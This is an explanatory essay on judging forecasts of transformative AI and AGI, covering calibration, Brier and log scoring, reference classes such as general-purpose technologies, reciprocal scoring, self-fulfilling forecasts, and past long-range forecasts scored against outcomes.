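# Calibrated confidence and historical analogies in forecasts of transformative AI

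## Calibration, reference classes and general-purpose technologies

Forecasts of transformative artificial intelligence (AI) are estimates of how likely AI is to change society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and when. AI researchers, company leaders, economists and skilled amateur forecasters all make them. To judge these forecasts, people can draw on forecasting research, which provides ways to check stated probabilities against what later happens, and on economic history, which records how steam, electricity and computers spread and what they changed.

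Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive differ widely. AGI is, loosely, AI that matches skilled humans across most or all cognitive work. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel gave 2050 as the year for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. A few months later, Demis Hassabis, a founder of the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said AGI was two to three years away, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

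Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies across a set of forecasts, so neither date is well or badly calibrated by itself. Of the things a calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. A median of 2050 puts equal probability on the event coming before and after that year. The panel would therefore be well calibrated if, over many questions of this kind, about half the events came before its median year. "Two to three years" is harder to judge because, without a stated probability, we don't know how often such ranges should contain the answer. If Hassabis meant 80% confidence, about 80% of his ranges should contain it.

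### What the dates refer to

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed version, which AI can satisfy in any of three ways:

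- It can do all the work of human scientists in developing some other technology, which then drives such a transition.
- It can do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, for example as surveillance or autonomous weapons.

No human-like mind is necessary. A system that did nothing but science could qualify.

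Karnofsky's definition sets a much higher bar than everyday talk of "transforming" an industry. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) separates three levels of practically irreversible change. Nuclear weapons changed one domain, warfare. Electricity changed most aspects of life. Only the agricultural and industrial revolutions changed the long-run measures of human welfare, and Karnofsky's definition requires change at this top level. The paper, however, uses "transformative AI" for the electricity level and "radically transformative" for the top one. A forecaster who says that AI will matter as much as electricity has therefore not predicted transformative AI in Karnofsky's sense.

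AGI, by contrast, is defined by what a system can do, and its definitions vary more. OpenAI's charter defines it as autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured over ten domains such as reasoning and memory. Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, sets two thresholds and dates them separately. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he gave even odds that minimal AGI, an agent that handles the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, would arrive by 2028. He expected "full AGI", which includes abilities such as devising new scientific theories, three to six years after that.

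Because "AGI" is loosely defined, people can disagree about whether a forecast of it came true. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun with the company's GPT-6 Astra model, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Huang could therefore score a forecast of "AGI by the end of 2026" as correct, while Walsh could score it as wrong.

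Even with a fixed definition, a date can refer to different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguish three:

| Target | What has to happen | Who usually forecasts it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it | Computer scientists |
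| Deployment | Widely used products or workflows include it | Few forecasters target it directly |
| Social change | It measurably affects productivity, jobs, security or the balance of power | Economists |

A researcher who says "AGI by 2030" and an economist who says "no major effect on jobs until 2045" can both be right, because a technology's economic effects can come long after it is developed. American manufacturing as a whole saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming the same delay for AI, which reaches users through the internet and might help with its own deployment.

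Some of the gap between 2050 and Hassabis's date comes from definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition requires AGI to be on commercial sale, so a system kept inside a laboratory would not count. It must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. But Hassabis's standard is hardly lower. He means the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has proposed training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it derives general relativity, a test very few 90th-percentile professionals would pass. So the two sides seem to disagree about how AI will develop as well as about what AGI means, which fits the observation by Sarma and colleagues that people with similar training and the same data often reach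 very different conclusions.

### Scoring ten forecasts

Suppose that three people state the chance of rain on each of ten days. The figures are invented.

| Day | Rain? | Ines | Karl | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| 2 | yes | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| 3 | yes | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| 4 | yes | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | no | 80% | 50% | 99% |
| 6 | yes | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| 7 | no | 20% | 50% | 1% |
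| 8 | no | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| 9 | no | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| 10 | no | 20% | 50% | 1% |
| **Mean Brier score** (lower is better) | | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.196 |
| **Mean log score** (higher is better) | | −0.50 | −0.69 | −0.93 |

Ines, Karl and Ruth each forecast the chance of rain on the same ten days. Ines is calibrated because it rained on four of the five days to which she gave 80% and on one of the five to which she gave 20%. Karl knows only that it rains on half the days at this time of year, so he says 50% every morning. It rained on five of the ten days, so he is perfectly calibrated too, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. He lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Ruth sorts the days exactly as Ines does and so discriminates just as well, but she is overconfident because it rains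 on only 80% of the days to which she gives 99%.

The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. On day 1 Ines scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and on day 5 she scores (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. Over the ten days she has eight scores of 0.04 and two of 0.64, an average of 0.16. Karl scores 0.25 every day. Ruth scores 0.0001 on eight days and 0.9801 on the other two.

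The average Brier score also splits exactly into three parts when one groups the days by the probability stated:

mean Brier score = *b*(1 − *b*) + average of (*p* − *f*)² − average of (*f* − *b*)²

Here *b* is the overall frequency of rain (0.5), *p* is the stated probability for a day, and *f* is how often it rained on the days that received that probability. The first term depends only on the weather, the second is the penalty for poor calibration, and the third is the reward for discrimination. Ines gets 0.25 + 0 − 0.09 = 0.16, Karl gets 0.25 + 0 − 0 = 0.25, and Ruth gets 0.25 + 0.036 − 0.09 = 0.196. Anyone who always states the base rate gets the same score as Karl, with no penalty and no reward.

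The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, Ines scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 on eight days and ln 0.2 = −1.61 on two, an average of −0.50. Ruth scores ln 0.01 = −4.61 on each of her two bad days, which puts her below Karl, although she beat him on the Brier score. The log score penalizes near-certainty that turns out wrong more heavily than the Brier score does, which matters for rare disasters. If a disaster happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.01% have nearly the same Brier scores, 0.980 and 0.9998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −9.2. A forecaster who gave it zero has a log score of minus infinity.

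Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters do best on average by stating the probabilities they believe. Someone who believes the chance of rain is 80% expects a Brier score of 0.16 from saying 80% and a worse score, 0.196, from saying 99%. If the score were the plain difference between probability and outcome, without squaring, the same person would expect 0.32 from saying 80% and 0.20 from saying 100%, and so would do better by exaggerating.

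On day 1 Ines said 80% and Karl said 50%, and both are calibrated. Two calibrated forecasters can differ widely about the same event if one knows more. The gap between the panel's and the founders' forecasts therefore does not prove that either group is badly calibrated, and a record of good calibration on other questions would not show which group has better information about AI. Nobody has a record on AGI itself, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses.

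Forecasters usually give dates as intervals, which can be too narrow or too wide. An 80% interval should contain the true date about 80% of the time. If a forecaster's 80% intervals contain it only 60% of the time, they are too narrow, and if they contain it every time, they are too wide by the same 20 percentage points of coverage. A forecaster whose intervals are too wide looks modest but has misreported what they know, and a planner who trusts those intervals will prepare for dates that the forecaster could have ruled out.

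A wide interval can also imply a strong opinion. A forecaster who claims total ignorance might spread the probability of AGI's arrival evenly over the hundred years from 2027 to 2126. That puts 3% on the first three years, so the forecaster is in effect 97% sure that AGI will not arrive by the end of 2029. This claim needs as much support as Hassabis's.

### Counting cases and arguing from one

Karl's 50% is a base rate, the frequency of an event in a reference class. A reference class is the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the case at hand. The class is large and fairly obvious for rain, but it is neither for a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky mentions two such transitions in roughly 10,000 years, one of them within about the last 300. Two in 10,000 years gives 0.4% for any twenty-year period, while one in 300 years gives nearly 7%,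 so the choice of window changes the answer about seventeenfold. The shorter window is also suspect because it starts shortly before the one event it counts. Karnofsky did not calculate a rate from these cases. He used them to argue that nobody should dismiss such a transition as unprecedented, and he based his own estimate, at least 10% within twenty years of 2016, mainly on detailed conversations about technical progress.

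Many writers turn instead to a class with more members, the general-purpose technologies. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General-Purpose Technologies*, set three criteria:

- **Pervasiveness.** Many other sectors use the technology as an input.
- **Potential for improvement.** The technology itself can keep getting better.
- **Innovational complementarities.** Progress in the technology makes research and development more productive in the sectors that use it.

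Their examples are the steam engine, the electric motor, semiconductors and computers. The third criterion is the main one that separates these from technologies that are merely useful and common. Electric motors lowered factories' energy bills and also opened up new ways of working. As Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb explain in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, inventions in the industries that use the technology prompt further invention in the industry that makes it, and this loop works against the usual diminishing returns. They assume for their analysis that AI is a general-purpose technology, but they treat this as an open question because AI might also be a late stage of information technology.

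Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone list only eight general-purpose technologies since 1770, from steam power to the internet, or about one every thirty years. That gives a rough but usable base rate for the arrival of another one, though it is much less informative about transformative AI. By their account, no single technology has clearly produced a change as large as the industrial revolution, although some historians would credit steam. The estimated share of these technologies that were transformative is therefore either zero or one in eight (12.5%), depending on that one disputed case. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also doubt that AI is just another general-purpose technology, since it may be a method that produces a cluster of technologies, and such clusters seem to have driven the great transitions.

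An argument by analogy starts from a single case. Someone who says that AI will spread as electricity did points to resemblances between the two and infers that something else carries over, such as a delay of decades before productivity rises. Unlike a base rate, which can be wrong because the forecaster counted the wrong cases, an analogy depends on whether the shared features caused the outcome. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the delays seen with information technology largely to the cost of "co-invention", the new processes and forms of organisation that a firm must devise before the technology pays off. If they are right, the electricity case is relevant to AI to the extent that firms have to reorganise their work around AI. The shared label "general-purpose" is not enough, since it also covers steam, which supplied power, and the internet, which supplied communication, and different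 firms stood to gain from each.

Even the closest pair of cases, electricity and information technology, differed. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, compared how the American economy responded to each. They found the two eras similar in outline, but electricity spread more broadly, and productivity slowed more in the era of information technology. A forecaster in 1970 who relied only on the history of electricity would have expected computers to spread more widely, and productivity to slow less, than actually happened.

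## Whether a probability for a one-time event can be tested

Someone who forecasts rain gets a result every day, but someone who forecasts AGI will get one at most, and if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should therefore not act on stated probabilities of AI catastrophe. They don't object to such forecasts as research, and they accept that companies may find them useful. But they oppose using a figure such as 10% over a few decades to justify burdensome restrictions, for example on publishing AI models for anyone to download. In their view, a government that limits people's freedom owes them an explanation, and it can't give one if its only basis is a probability that the forecaster can't explain.

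### Past cases, theory and judgment

On their account, a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, with a theory, or with a record of good judgment.

Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. A different choice of "similar" might change the estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. To estimate the risk of extinction caused by AI, people have tried counting extinct animal species, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build AI far more capable than people and whether people would lose control of it. They concede that no event has one correct reference class and that AI differs from other cases only in degree.

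A theory can help estimate the probability of an event that has never been observed. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. There is no comparable physics for AI. Some models estimate the computing power that AGI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain's, but this assumption is much less certain, and the models don't cover loss of control.

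That leaves judgment, and people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. In the largest tournament on the subject, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly unworried superforecaster (someone selected for an excellent record on short-range questions) differed by at least a factor of 100. Forecasters who can't show their reasoning can still point to their record, but a good record on one subject is little evidence of skill on a very different one. Few people would believe a brilliant election forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year, for example. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about AI catastrophe. They also claim that even a long record on suitable questions could not expose someone who overstates rare risks.

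### Telling an accurate forecaster from one who overstates rare risks

They support this claim with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G each forecast a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. F knows every true probability and states it. G knows them too but never states a probability below a floor, *e* = 1%. For an event with a one-in-a-million chance, G says 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. They ask how many forecasts it takes before F has a 95% chance of having the better score.

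G's floor matters only for events less likely than 1%, which are a share *e* of the total. On those events, F's average advantage is on the order of *e* by the log score and *e*² by the Brier score, so over all events it is on the order of *e*² and *e*³. Luck can hide an advantage this small. The variance of scores across events is about 0.1, so an average over *N* events has a standard error of √(0.1/*N*). For that error to be smaller than the advantage, *N* must be around 1/*e*⁴ for the log score and 1/*e*⁶ for the Brier score. With a floor of 1%, that is around a hundred million forecasts for the log score and a trillion for the Brier score.

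These huge numbers arise because F and G forecast different events. Nearly all of the luck in their scores comes from the 99% of events that the floor does not affect, and F may happen to get a harder set. Even a forecaster who knows every true probability *p* gets an average Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for coin tosses and 0.0099 for events with a 1% chance. Forecasters can therefore improve their averages just by choosing which questions to answer, as *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows.

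Suppose instead that F and G answer the same questions. On every question at or above 1% they give the same answer and get the same score, so those questions drop out of the comparison. On a question with a true probability *p* below *e*, F's log score minus G's is

- ln *p* − ln *e* if the event happens, which is a loss for F and has probability *p*;
- ln(1 − *p*) − ln(1 − *e*), or roughly *e* − *p*, if it does not happen, which is a small gain for F.

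If questions on which the two agree count as zero, F's advantage per question has a mean of *e*²/4 and a variance of about *e*²/4. F has a 95% chance of leading after *N* questions when the expected total lead is 1.645 standard deviations above zero, which requires *N* = 2.71 × variance ÷ mean². The same steps work for the Brier score.

| | Log score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's mean advantage per question | *e*²/4 | *e*³/3 |
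| Variance of that advantage | *e*²/4 | *e*⁴/3 |
| Questions needed if F and G answer the same ones | 10.8/*e*² = 108,000 | 8.1/*e*² = 81,000 |
| Questions needed if all are below 1% | about 1,080 | about 810 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor's figure, with different questions | 1/*e*⁴ = 100 million | 1/*e*⁶ = 1 trillion |

The final reduction, to roughly a thousand, comes from leaving out questions that can't distinguish between the two. This figure is approximate because the formula assumes a bell curve, which is a rough fit when only about five of a thousand such events would happen.

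A simpler check needs even fewer questions. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events, and none of them happens. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that result was 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is evidence that 1% was too high. Lower probabilities need more questions, about 3,000 for 0.1% and 30,000 for 0.01%.

Ordinary scoring rules can be used to detect a forecaster who overstates rare risks, but forecasters of AI catastrophe lack the few hundred or few thousand resolved questions similar enough to it for the result to carry over. Existing records hardly help even with other kinds of rare events. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) reports that the tournaments that identified the superforecasters, which American intelligence agencies sponsored, used questions about events to which experts had assigned probabilities between 10% and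 90%. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, who ran the winning programme, expect its benefits to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, and they say that nobody knows how quickly.

Researchers can get more rare events by simulating them. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tests language models on simulated worlds. Researchers can replay these worlds many times to estimate how likely an outcome was, whereas a real question resolves only once. The paper scores improbable outcomes separately because good overall calibration does not carry over well to rare events. Such a test can show whether a forecaster handles small probabilities sensibly, but not whether the forecaster understands AI.

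Where comparable questions do exist, their outcomes show that forecasters overstate some probabilities. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) compared two types of question on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. About 800 questions concerned events with a fixed date, such as an election result, and about 800 concerned events that could happen at any time before a deadline. Among forecasts of 25%, the fixed-date events happened 23.2% of the time and the deadline events 17.1% of the time. "Will AGI arrive by 2040?" is a deadline question, so this is a modest reason to suspect that people give such questions probabilities that are too high, although 25% is far from the tiny probabilities at issue in extinction.

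Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the log score's infinite penalty for a mistaken 0% pushes estimates up. The score does punish underestimates more, but the difference is limited. Saying 1% when the truth is 0.01% loses an average of 0.009 points per question, and the opposite mistake loses 0.036, about four times as much. If a forecaster thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%, the best report is the mean, 0.34%, which is 34 times the middle value. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the median may be closer to what people mean by a true belief. But the mean is the calibrated answer, because over many questions like this one, the event would happen 0.34% of the time if the forecaster's beliefs were right. The mean looks inflated only because the 1% possibility contributes almost all of the risk.

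### The case for stating a number anyway

Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on Astral Codex Ten, responds to critics who hold that a unique event has no probability. Alexander argues that a percentage gives information that a phrase like "very unlikely" leaves out. If an expert team uses that phrase about a Mars landing by 2050, listeners can't tell whether it means 5% or one in a million, and a space agency might act differently in each case. He also points to forecasting teams that are well calibrated on one-off political events, so a client who acts on their 17% will do better over time than one who picks another number. He accepts that probabilities about AI have much weaker support, but argues that nobody is wholly ignorant. Most technologies have not destroyed the world, which is a reason to start with a low estimate, and AI is more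 likely to do so than a new way to crack walnuts, which is a reason to raise it.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander about the principle. They differ over whether these particular numbers should carry weight in policy, where it matters how much a bare number leaves out. Alexander says that 50% is the right probability for both a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias, and that anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a figure can ask. Risk scientists want forecasters to volunteer that information. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) recommends that any statement of uncertainty describe the knowledge it is based on and the strength of that knowledge. It also allows ranges, such as "between 25% and 50%", when an assessor can't honestly be more exact. This seems the better practice for a government, because it has to defend its decision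 to people who never had the chance to ask.

Numbers also let people check a forecast indirectly, through events that should come first. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 10%, believes that a visible warning event by 2035 would precede it in nine out of ten cases, and gives that event a 40% chance. These estimates imply a 22.5% chance of catastrophe if the warning comes (9% ÷ 40%) and a 1.7% chance if it does not (1% ÷ 60%). The 40% estimate is testable even though the catastrophe estimate is not, and a person who still says 10% in 2036 after no warning has to explain what changed. Someone who says only "It is a serious risk" makes no such commitment. This check works only to the extent that people can name warning events that would change their estimates.

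Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a more practical case for publishing estimates in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that speakers in hearings and policy debates about AI already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely state how large they think it is. Published estimates at least give people something to disagree with. Karger acknowledges that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains." He also understands why officials prefer an analyst who explains the mechanisms to a figure from a crowd of strangers.

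If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but their claim that restrictions would probably make catastrophe more likely is itself a forecast. A reader commenting on their essay asked why the policies should not also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to limit people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle for deciding who has to argue first, but it does not establish whether the risk is high or low.

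Tetlock and colleagues make the corresponding point in reply to Nassim Taleb and his co-authors, who had dismissed forecasting tournaments as useless for rare disasters and favoured strict precaution against systemic risks. Tetlock's group argues that without some judgment of how likely a disaster is, anyone with a frightening enough story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. The decision to ban a technology or leave it alone depends on a probability, even if nobody states it.

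### Scoring forecasters against each other

If the outcome will never be known, organisers can still reward forecasters for predicting what other good forecasters will say. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, split people with strong records into separate teams and paid each person according to how close their forecast was to the other team's median. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, then proposed the method for extinction risks and other long-range questions.

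Whether this draws out honest forecasts depends on what people expect of each other. In the paper's example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and each wins a prize if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by changing only their own answer. The two answers that take less work stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works hard, if the prize is worth the effort, and if everyone believes that hard work leads to the same answer.

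The paper also gives a more general model, in which each forecaster receives a noisy signal of the truth and can reduce the noise by making more effort. Each forecaster wants to be close both to the truth and to the average of the other forecasts. If the signals are unbiased, a forecaster's own signal is the best guess at both, so the best strategy is to report it. A larger prize then leads to more effort and better forecasts.

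The method depends on the assumption that signals are unbiased. Suppose that everyone's information about AI is too alarming by the same amount. Each forecast and the average are then too high by that amount, so the distance between them does not change. Everyone earns the same prizes as they would without the bias, and the organiser sees close agreement. A shared bias towards complacency would stay hidden in the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the assumptions hold for AI catastrophe, because more effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth when there is so little evidence to find. Once a tournament has published its medians, later forecasters can also use them to guess easily what others will say, so the estimates may converge without anyone learning more about AI.

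Karger and colleagues discuss four ways the method can fail: forecasters may adjust for biases they expect in others, leave out information they think others lack, make little effort, or collude. Their remedies, which include large teams, anonymity and forecasters with good records, deal better with individual misbehaviour than with an error that a whole field shares.

A randomized experiment tested the method with 1,284 online participants and ten questions about outcomes a few weeks ahead, such as the weather, oil prices and COVID-19 cases. One group could win money for accuracy, another could win money for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The table gives median errors in standard deviations relative to the control group's average, so more negative values are better.

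| Group | Error of the middle estimate | Error over the whole stated range |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| No reward for either | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The two rewarded groups did equally well on the middle estimate. Those rewarded for matching did slightly worse on the whole range, which includes each person's 5% and 95% points, and the difference was statistically significant. The ends of the range matter most for rare risks. The design also favored the method, because the superforecasters whom participants had to match were themselves competing for accuracy on questions with real answers. As *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out, this means the experiment did not really test groups that only predict each other.

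In August 2020, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how many American COVID-19 deaths each of 13 policies would prevent. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody could check those effects directly, but the teams also forecast total deaths. Their median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000, near the top quarter of their range. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of September. The teams had agreed with each other while badly underestimating the epidemic, though their ranking of the policies may still have been roughly right, and later research supports parts of it.

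### Forecasts that change the outcome

People's responses to a forecast can alter the thing it predicts. The standard example, which Sarma and colleagues apply to AI, is Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady pace. The semiconductor industry built its shared technology plans around the trend, and companies invested to keep up with it because they expected their rivals to do so. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy." The trend's long success is therefore weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, since the forecast helped keep it going. Forecasts of early AGI could similarly speed up the work by attracting money and researchers, and forecasts of late AGI could slow it down.

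A forecast of disaster can lead people to take precautions that prevent it, in which case the forecaster gets a poor score for useful advice. The stated probability is also ambiguous unless the forecaster says whether it accounts for possible precautions. Suppose catastrophe has a 10% chance without new precautions and a 2% chance with them, and governments are 75% likely to adopt them. One forecaster says 10%, meaning the chance without precautions. Another says 4%, the weighted average of both possibilities (0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2%). Their forecasts differ by a factor of two and a half even though they agree on all the underlying probabilities. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor noted that asteroid forecasters avoid this problem by leaving human action out. That is hard to do cleanly for AI, because companies work on making their systems controllable as part of ordinary product development.

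A government choosing a policy needs to know what difference the policy would make, and simple conditional questions can mislead about that. Karger and colleagues explain that a forecaster might predict more COVID-19 deaths "if the government mandates masks" than without a mandate, while believing that masks save lives, because governments tend to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. To avoid this, their study asked forecasters to assume that each policy took effect immediately, with everything else the same. Forecasters could treat a pause in AI development or a licensing rule the same way, although the answers would be no easier to check.

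### Planning without a single probability

A policymaker often needs to know only whether the probability is above or below some threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the usual starting point, that the expected loss is the probability of the event times *L*, the average loss if it happens. A measure that costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the risk is then worth taking when the probability exceeds *C*/(*rL*).

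In an invented example, a catastrophe would cost 1,000,000 units, a monitoring programme costs 1, a restriction on AI development costs 1,000, and either measure would cut the risk by a tenth. Monitoring is worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe is above 0.001%, and the restriction is worth its cost if the chance is above 1%. If credible estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, everyone whose estimate is in that range should support monitoring, and no further forecasting would change this. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on whose estimate is right, so the quality of the forecasts matters a great deal. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that some people set the cost of catastrophe, *L*, so high, by counting all the people who might ever live, that the threshold falls almost to zero. Any probability then justifies any measure, and there is no point in estimating it. They compare this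 reasoning to Pascal's wager.

Sarma and colleagues similarly separate policies that make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050 from policies that depend on the date. The first group includes technical expertise in government, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, and channels for international coordination. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements and waiting to see how jobs change. They warn that a government that prepares too little may face dangerous systems without safeguards, while one that regulates too early may protect large companies from start-ups and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost.

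This approach still depends on forecasts, because someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to plan for and which signs should prompt a change of course. Better forecasts also let policymakers catch the same share of threats with fewer false alarms. Using rough figures based on the intelligence tournaments, Tetlock and colleagues estimate that a policymaker who wants to catch half of the real threats would have to accept false alarms in 16% of harmless cases when relying on superforecasters, and in 31% when relying on ordinary forecasters. The policymaker decides how many false alarms are acceptable.

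Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when, for instance, AI systems can independently complete software projects that take several weeks or do more than half of AI research. They advise against tying automatic responses to such signs, since AI has already passed milestones that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy. Waiting for signs may also leave too little time to prepare. Expanded unemployment insurance and retraining take years to legislate and set up, so a government that starts only when jobs begin to disappear will have them ready too late.

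## Past forecasts checked against outcomes

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but researchers have scored older forecasts about politics and technology, and recent ones about AI up to a year ahead. These forecasts show three kinds of error. Some get the direction wrong, by predicting too much change, too little change, or a gain where there is a loss. Some give intervals that are too narrow, and some answer questions so vague that nobody can say whether the forecast came true.

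### Forecasts up to 25 years ahead

Many old long-range forecasts are too vague to check clearly against outcomes. Luke Muehlhauser, in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years in advance and found little he could learn from. One forecast from 1964 expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It came true if playing chess better than people is enough, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but not if the machine also had to reason about ordinary life.

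More exact forecasts had other faults. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Few exercises included a simple baseline, such as extending the existing trend, to show how hard the questions were. Scoring could go wrong too. In a study that Open Philanthropy commissioned, scorers treated each of about 400 old forecasts as a prediction of when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985, and the scorers marked it as 13 years off because the antennas were already there in 1972.

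The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing the questions himself. For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He asked each of them about roughly seventeen outcomes in each of four countries, two inside their specialism and two outside it. Most questions had three possible answers, such as faster, slower or unchanged economic growth, and the experts gave a probability for each. The table converts the scores that Open Philanthropy quotes from the book into percentages.

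| Forecasts | Typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency | Share of the variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 16% |
| Specialists, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 16 points | 13% |
| Non-specialists, 1–2 years ahead | 15 points | 14% |
| Non-specialists, mostly 3–5 years ahead | 14 points | 13% |

Specialists did hardly better than people from other fields, and on subjects such as changes of leader they had trouble beating a forecaster who assumed that past frequencies would continue. A typical gap of 15 points is a sizeable calibration error, though these scores don't show whether the probabilities were too extreme or too cautious. Accuracy fell only a little with distance. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) rejects two common readings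 of the book, that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts and that nobody can forecast beyond five years. It rejects the second because the book had no data that could settle it.

Their own paper has such data. In 1988 Tetlock asked 13 forecasters which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 forecasters the same question and also asked them about 40 possible border changes and secessions. The last deadlines passed in 2022. The table gives the Brier scores (lower is better).

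| Forecast | Nuclear, 10 years | Nuclear, 25 years | Borders, 10 years | Borders, 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Nothing will change" | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| The actual base rate, for every case | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The base rate in the second row is known only in hindsight, so beating it takes skill. Over 25 years, nuclear specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did go nuclear and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for non-specialists. When specialists put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists, so they were not just raising more alarms. Specialist knowledge did not help with forecasts of border changes. The average bias was small, with forecasters putting the 25-year risk of nuclear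 spread 6 percentage points too high and the risk of border changes 3 points too low.

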